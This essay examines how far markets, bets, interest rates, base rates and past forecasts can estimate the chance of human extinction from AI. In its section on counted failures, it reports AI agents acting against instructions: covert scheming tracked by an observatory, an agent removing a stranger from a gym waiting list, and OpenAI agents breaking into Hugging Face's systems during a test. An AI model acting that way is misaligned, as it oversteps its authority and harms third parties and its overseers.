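Bettors tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes and underpay for likely ones, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. To measure it, they group past bets by price and check how often each group paid out. If shares bought at 5 cents pay out 3% of the time, their buyers lose 40% of their money on average. Nobody can do this for extinction, because nobody would be left to record a "yes". Any correction for the bias would have to come from markets on sport or elections, which usually resolve much sooner.

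Part of the distortion arises even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose all traders agree on the true probability of an ordinary event three years away, one that leaves everybody alive, and can earn 5% a year by investing elsewhere.

| True probability | Most they would pay for "yes" | Yes price above which they buy "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 cents | 14.5% |
| 50% | 43 cents | 57% |

Nobody gains by trading when the price is between the two limits. The gap is nearly 14 points in both rows, but the upper limit is 17 times the lower one for the unlikely event and only 1.3 times for the even chance. An event like this could be priced at 10% when its true probability is 1%, even though the market can pay both sides. Traders who enjoy a long shot, or who buy "yes" to express concern, can keep the price near the upper limit, and sceptics have no financial reason to bet against them.

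### Forecasts without money

Metaculus users don't have to tie up any money, but their scores have the same flaw as a yes share. A scoring rule is proper only if the forecaster receives a score in every outcome. If she is scored only when humanity survives, she scores highest by entering the lowest probability of extinction the site allows, whatever she believes. For example, if she thinks extinction has a 30% chance and humanity survives, the Baseline score gives her about 49 points for entering 30% and 99.9 points for entering 0.1%.

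One forecaster complains that there's no incentive to do well on the extinction questions, and says that some users have joked about forecasting low because nobody will score them if everyone is dead. He also thinks that one of his comments moved the community's estimate by about 10%, which suggests that users were at least reading arguments. In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus says that it encourages forecasters to predict their true beliefs where extinction biases the incentives.

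Most users seem to forecast honestly, or at least don't fully follow the incentive to enter the minimum probability. If more than half of them had entered the minimum, the median for extinction before 2100 would be 0.1% instead of 1%. A score that arrives in 2100 is probably too distant to motivate many people to lie, or to work hard on their forecasts.

### Bets paid in advance

A simple way to let a pessimist profit from being right is to pay her first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes a bet of this kind, in which Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017. If unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world, so the bet covers misalignment but not misuse.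 If either man dies, his heirs take over, although Yudkowsky's have to pay only if they inherit more than $200 from him.

Yudkowsky gets to use $100 even if he's right. But the arrangement is also a loan, and Caplan sees it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles over the period. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could sensibly take Yudkowsky's side if a bank would charge them a higher rate.

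Later bets implied much higher interest rates. In 2024, at Greg Colbourn's request, Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation, a real rate of about 21% a year. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that Colbourn made a similar bet with him on the terms Yudkowsky had accepted, with $250 up front and $500 due in 2030.

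Under his bet with Grilo, Colbourn received €10,000 and will owe €20,000 if humanity survives to the end of 2027. These terms suggest that he puts the chance of extinction by then at around 50%, the probability at which they would be fair, and he says this is roughly what he believes. But a commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, objects that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000. Extinction would cancel that debt too, so the loan is better for Colbourn at any probability of extinction. At the 10% interest he was paying on loans backed by cryptocurrency, he would owe about €14,200.

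Colbourn answers that banks won't lend to him without a steady income, that the rate on crypto loans could rise, and that his main motive is to show he's serious. That's a reasonable motive for a campaigner, but it means the terms reflect how much he would pay for publicity as well as what he believes.

The optimist also worries that the pessimist won't pay. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive at least 60% of the agreed sum, on average, to beat the stock market, and he expected 90%. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 but couldn't find a good way to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. Escrow would guarantee payment, but the pessimist would have to lock up twice what she received and would have nothing extra to spend before the predicted extinction.

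Caplan says that none of the people he has met who fear AI doom claim to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he takes this as a sign that they don't really believe it. This is weak evidence, because many of them are trying to prevent extinction and would have to live with their debts if they succeeded. Extra spending now also wouldn't do much to make up for being killed. Still, the bets have one clear advantage over a yes share, because they pay the pessimist while she's alive to use the money.

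### What interest rates can show

Anyone who borrows money for 30 years receives it now and repays it only if there is still a world to repay it in. Government bonds are therefore a huge market in something like Caplan's bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use them to argue that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If investors expected AI to kill them, they would have little reason to save. If they expected it to make them rich, they would also save less, because they could spend more now and still be well off later. Either way, lenders would be scarce and interest rates would be high. The standard formula is

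r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, including their chance of dying, g is the growth of consumption, and σ is how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time.

In their main calculation, the yearly chance of transformative AI starts at 2% and rises to 4%. When it arrives, there's a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. The model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never comes. A 50% chance of it by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the rate. The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By March, when Halperin recorded the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), it had reached 2.75%, the highest for at least 20 years but still within the historical range. He thought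 monetary policy was the likely reason for the rise, and said the method only really rules out explosive change within a short time.

More fundamentally, the method barely distinguishes expectations of extinction from expectations of great wealth. In the model, raising the chance that AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% raises the interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so a high rate would show that investors expected one of these outcomes, but not which.

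The method also can't detect small risks. A yearly chance of extinction raises ρ, and therefore the interest rate, by about the same amount. If the risk is spread evenly up to 2100, the Metaculus median of 1% adds 0.01 percentage points and Manifold's 14% adds 0.2. The US 30-year rate rose by about two points in 2022 alone, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with AI. A belief that humanity will probably be dead within ten years would add about seven points, so interest rates can provide evidence against it, but they can't distinguish a 1% risk by 2100 from a 14% risk.

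The argument also assumes that markets are efficient. Chow and colleagues estimate that if interest rates ought to be three percentage points higher, investors could easily make $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds, so it would be surprising if professionals had missed it. But that bet pays only if other investors change their minds in time, so a trader would not profit if a misaligned AI killed everyone overnight. Chow and colleagues accept this, and reply that someone who expects such a sudden end could still gain by borrowing at today's low rates.

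Researchers have found historical evidence that real interest rates rise with economic growth, but essentially none on how existential risk affects them. The best substitute is evidence about individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings suggest that people invest less when they expect to die early, but they don't show that investors would notice a risk to the whole species. Disasters that leave survivors may lower interest rates, because people save as a precaution.

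Other economists doubt that faster growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues concede that faster growth needn't make people save less if AI creates new goods they badly want, or if they care only about being richer than their neighbours. Neither case affects the prediction that extinction risk raises rates.

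In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca finds that interest rates rise substantially as households compete for wealth that will later give them control of AI labour. In his newer model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate instead falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

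Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the average release either cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Thirty cuts of the second kind would add up to almost three points a year, more than the entire 30-year real rate at the end of 2022, so that interpretation is hard to believe unless investors added the risk back between releases.

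Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a more optimistic explanation. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, so good news about AI makes government debt safer and investors accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year could lower yields by about 0.7 points, far more than the observed fall. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), in which yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. None of the explanations so far accounts for all of these findings, so the same fall in yields could mean that investors have become either more hopeful or less hopeful about AI.

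Corporate spending suggests much higher expectations for AI than bond yields do. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) concludes that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. This spending is evidence of expected profits but not of expected danger, because a company that expected AI to kill everyone would have no reason to build a data centre for the years afterwards.

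## Is there a base rate for AI alignment outcomes?

If neither prices nor interest rates show how likely an AI catastrophe is, forecasters can instead look at how often similar events have happened, which is called the base rate. No AI system has caused human extinction, so a forecaster has to choose a reference class, a set of past cases that seem comparable, and that choice can change the estimate by a factor of thousands. People have begun counting less serious failures, such as AI agents acting against instructions, but these counts have their own problems.

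### Counting the years without a catastrophe

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It treats every possible yearly probability as equally plausible at the start and shifts towards the low ones with each uneventful year. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is 1/(n + 2). The chance of getting through m more years is

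(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

so the chance of at least one event in those m years is m/(n + m + 1). For extinction by AI in the 74 years to 2100, the answer depends almost entirely on when the count begins:

| Counting starts | Years without the event | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 | 87% |
| 1956, with AI research | 70 | 51% |
| With *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.025% |

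Each of these has a problem. A forecaster who began counting in 2016 would have given AI a 50% chance of killing everyone in the first year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* treats this as the rule's main fault, since the rule ignores whatever people already knew at the start. The rule would also have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950 alone. Starting in 1956 makes the risk look too low, because it includes decades when no computer program could have threatened humanity. And 300,000 years of human survival are evidence about natural risks such as volcanoes and asteroids, not about AI. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses a more cautious 200,000 years and concludes that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. It adds that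 no such guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors didn't face.

The rule's answer also depends on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil's corrected formula puts the chance of an earthquake in the next t years, after T years without one, at t/(T + t), which is 50% here whatever the unit. For AI, the correction only changes the figure from 87% to 88%.

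A more useful fix is to replace the 50% chance for the first year with one based on history or common sense. If that chance is 1/M, the formula becomes m/(n + m + M − 1).

| Chance in the first year | By 2100, counting from 2016 | By 2100, counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace) | 87% | 51% |
| 1% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If the first-year chance is low, the start date doesn't matter, but the result is then little more than the forecaster's initial guess multiplied by the number of years.

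Counting years may be the wrong approach, because it suits dangers that are equally likely every year, such as an asteroid strike. A commenter under *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* calls AI a "step risk", meaning that most of the danger comes with the transition to systems more capable than people. If that's right, the years without a catastrophe before the transition provide almost no evidence about it.

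### What survivors can and can't learn from surviving

People could also never find human extinction in their own past. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argue that our survival doesn't even rule out that cosmic disasters sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Earth may have been extremely lucky, and only lucky planets would have observers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

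*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model in which a single catastrophe happens with probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that survivors have the catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that chance is about 9%. Survivors who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

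Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. Suppose a disaster that always kills everyone has either a 1% or a 50% chance of happening each century, and both rates seem equally likely at first. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving ten centuries at the low rate and a 0.1% chance at the high one. So people alive after ten centuries should be about 99.9% sure that the rate is the low one. Any survivors would see a history without extinctions, but there probably wouldn't be any survivors if the rate were high. For disasters that kill everyone only some of the time, Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true rate.

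The dispute is over whether people can treat their own existence, this late in history, as evidence or must take it as given. I think most statisticians would side with Thomas, since they would readily draw the same conclusion from a coin that landed tails a thousand times. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also found that the bias is limited even if we take our existence as given. If extinction were common, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so early, and would look back on a short history. In their basic model, the correction changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if intelligent observers need a long and nearly fixed time to develop.

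The dispute matters less for AI than it seems to, because the relevant history is short. If AI had had a 5% chance of killing everyone in each of the past ten years, humanity would still have had about a 60% chance of surviving them.

### Species, inventions and prophecies

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes that don't depend on counting quiet years for AI. His figures for a period of fifty years include these:

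| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species faced with a far more capable one | Share that go extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
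| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest mean is more than 1,200 times the lowest. After weighing the classes in several ways, Freitas-Groff estimates a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. The whole set of classes gives higher estimates for loss of control, with AI ending up with control of 5% to 60% of the resources humanity has now.

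Displaced species are a possible reference class because the usual arguments about superhuman AI apply to intelligence in general. If more capable agents tend to take resources from less capable ones, humans should have done this to other animals, and they have. But humans are only one example, and the animals they displaced did not design, train or test them, as people do with AI.

Inventions are perhaps the most natural reference class for AI. *A toy model for technological existential risk* models each new technology as a ball drawn from an urn, where a black ball ends humanity and every ball so far has been white. Freitas-Groff uses a starting assumption that gives the next ball a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of being black after n white ones. Sorting past threats into about seven broad categories gives 6%, and counting about 80 separate inventions gives 0.6%. Laplace's own rule would roughly double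 both. The record is also much weaker evidence than it looks. Even if each of the seven categories had a 49% chance of causing extinction, there would still be about a 1% chance that none had done so. None of the earlier inventions could pursue a goal that its makers hadn't intended, which is what worries people about AI.

Sceptics prefer failed prophecies as the reference class. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, points out that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the optimists' secular examples, including nuclear power, overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doom-mongering write that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

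This class has a flaw that the others lack, because a correct prediction of extinction would leave nobody to record it. Warnings of smaller disasters sometimes come true. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 followed within months. People prevented other disasters by acting on warnings, which is how the optimists themselves explain Y2K. The record of failed predictions is therefore encouraging if people also act on warnings about AI, but it doesn't justify ignoring them.

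Critics call this sort of exchange "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that the exchange at least shows what a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That's true, but someone who wants to know whether the risk is 0.01% or 10% still has to choose a class, and base rates can't determine which one is right.

### Can any method justify a number?

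In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued October 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by past frequencies in a reference class, by theory or by judgement, and that none of these works for extinction by AI.

They acknowledge that no reference class is perfect. The choice of data might change the estimate of a driver's accident risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, the estimates differ far more, and none of the proposed reference classes contains any information about whether people can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

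Theory can sometimes make up for a missing base rate. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable data or theory links today's AI systems to extinction, so forecasters usually break the danger into steps and multiply their probabilities. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gets about 1.6% for a catastrophe this way, but stresses that the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, which makes a single average misleading.

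That leaves judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a brilliant election forecaster who announces an alien landing deserves no special trust. They also consider two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare dangers.

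That conclusion is too strong, because most of those forecasts are needed only to average out the luck of having different questions. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. On those events, the logarithmic scores differ by about ε/4 on average, with a variance of about ε/4, where ε is the 1% floor. The better forecaster therefore needs roughly 2.7 × 4/ε, or about 1,100, questions about such events to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. A platform could ask that many. It would still be unclear whether skill with ordinary rare events carries over to extinction, so their alien example is a stronger argument than their arithmetic.

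Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. They think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and they reject the idea that a unique event can't have a probability. In *Probability and nuclear war*, Wiblin criticizes people who hold that idea and conclude that the chance of nuclear war must be 50/50. He says the quickest way to refute them is to ask for several probabilities at once. If the chance is 50% for next year and also 50% for the next century, the other 99 years must be perfectly safe. Narayanan and Kapoor make the narrower argument that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may build, and that a forecaster's feeling that the probability is 10% isn't enough.

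Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, but vaguer than numbers. Numbers also let people see how a crowd's view changes. Metaculus users gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before it happened, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both ways. This example supports forecasting wars, but it doesn't answer the objection about extinction, because wars have plenty of precedents.

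Her other example is a better argument for using numbers, though partly by accident. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled attack that shuts down the US power grid, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Readers would probably have missed the contradiction if she had written "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead.

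One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor asks how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they can say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer. The same reader asks why the policies they recommend, which help even if the risk is negligible, shouldn't also have to work if it is high. Another reader raises a difficulty for both sides. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to kill us if we do nothing, but AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them.

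Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no past frequency supports a figure such as 10%, and a policymaker who treats it like an insurer's estimate is making a mistake. The same argument applies to a figure such as 0.01%. Governments will still have to act on some view of the danger, and a rough number with stated reasons is easier to criticise than a verbal description.

### Failures that people have counted

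Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that we may learn something about catastrophic risks from AI failures that cause smaller losses of money or life, which we can observe, unlike extinction. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts this, because a trend line through deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction but would describe current systems, not the future ones people fear. Even so, these smaller failures are themselves alignment outcomes, and there is data on them.

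The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 incidents in September 2026. It covers alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system. People submit cases by hand, mostly from public reports. Many of these incidents have nothing to do with misalignment. For example, one recent entry concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate system to track a woman he was seeing. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) reports 346 incidents for 2025, of which 179 involved deepfake impersonation, where the AI did what its user wanted.

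*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) has the same limitation. It states that it counts published reports, so it misses attacks that nobody wrote up. It lists 289 cyberattacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did, with 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. In 197 of the 289, AI only assisted a human.

The Loss of Control Observatory is more relevant to the question. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with government backing and looks for clear evidence of scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing aims its user didn't intend) or related behaviour. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, and over 1,600 since the start of the year. (The match with the AI Incident Database's total is a coincidence.) In one case, an agent removed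 a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. The observatory finds its cases in posts on X, mostly by software developers, so it misses incidents that users don't notice or don't post.

The companies' own disclosures are another source of evidence. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a test. Breakthrough Journal's writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but this doesn't matter for a base rate, since the agents violated their instructions either way. In late September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cited an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents, not all of them at OpenAI. Only days earlier, OpenAI had spoken of dozens. Most of the incidents Axios reported weren't known to have caused harm outside the companies.

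The public total had grown by a factor of hundreds or more within days, and the agents can't have become that much worse in the meantime. What changed was how much the public knew, and perhaps what counted as an incident. Any count of this kind is a product:

reported incidents = tasks × failures per task × share noticed × share reported

None of these incident counts includes the total number of tasks agents carried out. Thirty thousand incidents would mean one failure in 100,000 tasks if agents had carried out three billion, and one in 100 if they had carried out three million. Reports could also double without agents misbehaving more often, if people gave them 50% more tasks in July than in June and news of the Hugging Face break-in made users a third more likely to report what they saw. Companies test agents in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a failure rate from tests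 may not apply to ordinary use.

### Which questions have a base rate now?

Even flawed counts are enough for some questions. Take the chance that, within the next year, the public learns of another case in which a laboratory's agents acted on outside systems without authorisation. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for S events in a fixed period T gives a probability of 1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1) for at least one more in the next period t. Suppose we count up to September 2026, and include either just two cases (Hugging Face and a German website that Marcus mentions) or two dozen:

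| Known cases | Counting from January 2026 | Counting from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 51% |
| 24 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The start date matters a good deal with two cases but hardly at all with 24, so only the larger count provides a base rate. The formula assumes independent events at a steady rate, but dozens of incidents from one flawed training run would be closer to a single event. Companies could also fix the problem or stop disclosing it. A forecaster should probably say around 95%. Whether forecasters saw such incidents coming is a separate question.

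Forecasters could calculate a base rate for how often agents misbehave per task once companies publish the number of tasks alongside the failures. The same goes for how often an incident does serious damage. For now, readers can conclude from "most" only that fewer than half of the known incidents did demonstrable harm outside the companies.

Base rates stop being a useful guide somewhere around the larger accidents. Metaculus users put an 80% chance on an AI malfunction that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. If nothing has qualified so far, Laplace's rule gives 31% for the next five years when the count starts in 2016, and 7% when it starts in 1956. Forecasters who say 80% are therefore predicting that the future will differ from the past, perhaps because agents now do so much more. They may well be right, but their forecast isn't based on a past frequency.

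The only base rate for extinction is a range, from 0.01% to 17% by 2070, depending on the reference class. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament's superforecasters (0.38%), its AI experts (3%) and Manifold's traders (14%) all fall within that range, even though they run to 2100.

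## How accurate have forecasts about AI been so far?

Base rates leave such a wide range for the probability of extinction by AI that anyone who wants a narrower estimate has to rely on forecasters' judgement. We can check that judgement by looking at how the same kinds of forecaster did on AI questions that are now settled. Most of those questions are about what AI systems can do, and the most common error has been to underestimate it. There is far less evidence on the accuracy of forecasts about harm.

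### Metaculus up to 2023

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its own AI forecasts. The review covered 64 settled yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the performance-weighted Metaculus Prediction had 0.182. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25.

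Metaculus was responding to a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", based on a Brier score of 0.237. According to the company, that score covered only a small subset of its AI questions, whereas its own review pooled four AI categories. If the subset had been half of the 64 questions, the other half would have averaged about 0.177, so the same crowd could look either near chance or fairly skilled depending on which questions are counted as AI questions.

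The company also simulated how well a perfectly calibrated crowd would have done. It treated each question's average Community Prediction as the true probability, drew random outcomes for all 64 questions, calculated the score and repeated this many times. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than Metaculus's actual score of 0.207, so a perfectly calibrated crowd could easily have got that score.

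This doesn't show that the crowd was calibrated, because 64 questions are too few to reveal a moderate error. But the simulation helps settle whether the forecasts were near chance. A forecast of p has an expected Brier score of 0.25 − (p − 0.5)² if p is the true probability, and 0.25 + (p − 0.5)² if the event is a coin toss. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the real score of 0.207, so their average must have been roughly 0.19, which is 0.06 below 0.25. On 64 coin tosses, the same forecasts would have averaged about 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.03. The real score is much closer to 0.19, so if the questions were reasonably independent, Metaculus is right that its users did better than chance.

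Still, chance is an easy baseline to beat. If 35% of the questions resolved yes, someone who said 35% every time would have scored 0.2275, and the Community Prediction would have been only 9% better. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most. That may be true, but it is difficult to tell whether the questions are harder or forecasters are worse at them.

The crowd seems to have done better on numbers and dates. For these, users enter a probability distribution, and Metaculus scored it by averaging the Brier scores of all the yes-or-no forecasts it implies, such as whether something will happen by 2025 or by 2026. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, a 44% improvement on the 0.172 scored by a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range. On yes-or-no questions, the improvement over a forecast of 50% was 17%. This comparison somewhat overstates the crowd's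 skill on numbers and dates, because whoever writes a question also chooses its range, and an even spread over a very wide range is easy to beat.

On these questions the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.103, slightly worse than the plain median. It pushes the crowd's forecasts towards greater confidence, which helps if the crowd is underconfident. In the comments, Metaculus explained that its users had been overconfident on the AI questions where they did worst, so the adjustment made those forecasts worse.

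A commenter asked for the data because Metaculus had a conflict of interest in grading itself. The company pointed him to its public data interface and offered to share the code. Metaculus's list of subjects includes AI capabilities, funding, laws, export bans and hardware, but not accidents or misbehaving systems. Metaculus warns that a good record across these subjects doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question.

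### The tournament's settled questions

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions, so their accuracy is easier to compare. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results on four measures of AI progress:

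| AI measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and superforecasters were further off on every measure. But the four results clearly aren't independent. Better language models raised all of the scores, so a forecaster who misjudged how fast the models would improve would have been wrong on all four. If we count the results as a single surprise, they are between two and four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If we treated them as independent, the ratio would be about 65. The lower ratio still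 favours the experts, but it is weak evidence for preferring one group's views about AI.

The participants made these forecasts before ChatGPT came out, but earlier forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the actual scores fell far into the upper tail of their forecast distributions.

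The tournament also covered climate technology, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Although the experts had an advantage on AI, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most accurate and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

Forecasts about climate technology help to explain this. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about two technologies, and further from the actual results. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the median forecasts were 600,000 tonnes a year from experts and 320,000 from superforecasters, but the actual figure was about 10,000. Specialists may simply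 tend to expect quick progress in their own field, and AI did progress quickly.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, however, had found that experts' answers resembled those of non-experts in older predictions about AI.

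Individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, though, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly, and made up for it on other questions. Simple rules are a more serious problem when judging forecasts of disaster, because someone who always predicts "no disaster" will have an excellent record until one happens.

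The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which is encouraging for Metaculus because its Community Prediction is also a median. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Combining forecasts cancels out errors in different directions, such as those caused by one person's carelessness or another's enthusiasm. It can't remove an error that most people share, and in 2022 nearly everyone seems to have underestimated language models.

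### Early results from LEAP

Forecasters have had several years to learn from these surprises, but the first results from LEAP, the same institute's expert panel, suggest that many still underestimate AI progress. However, the evidence is less dramatic than it looks.

In its fourth wave, held in November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

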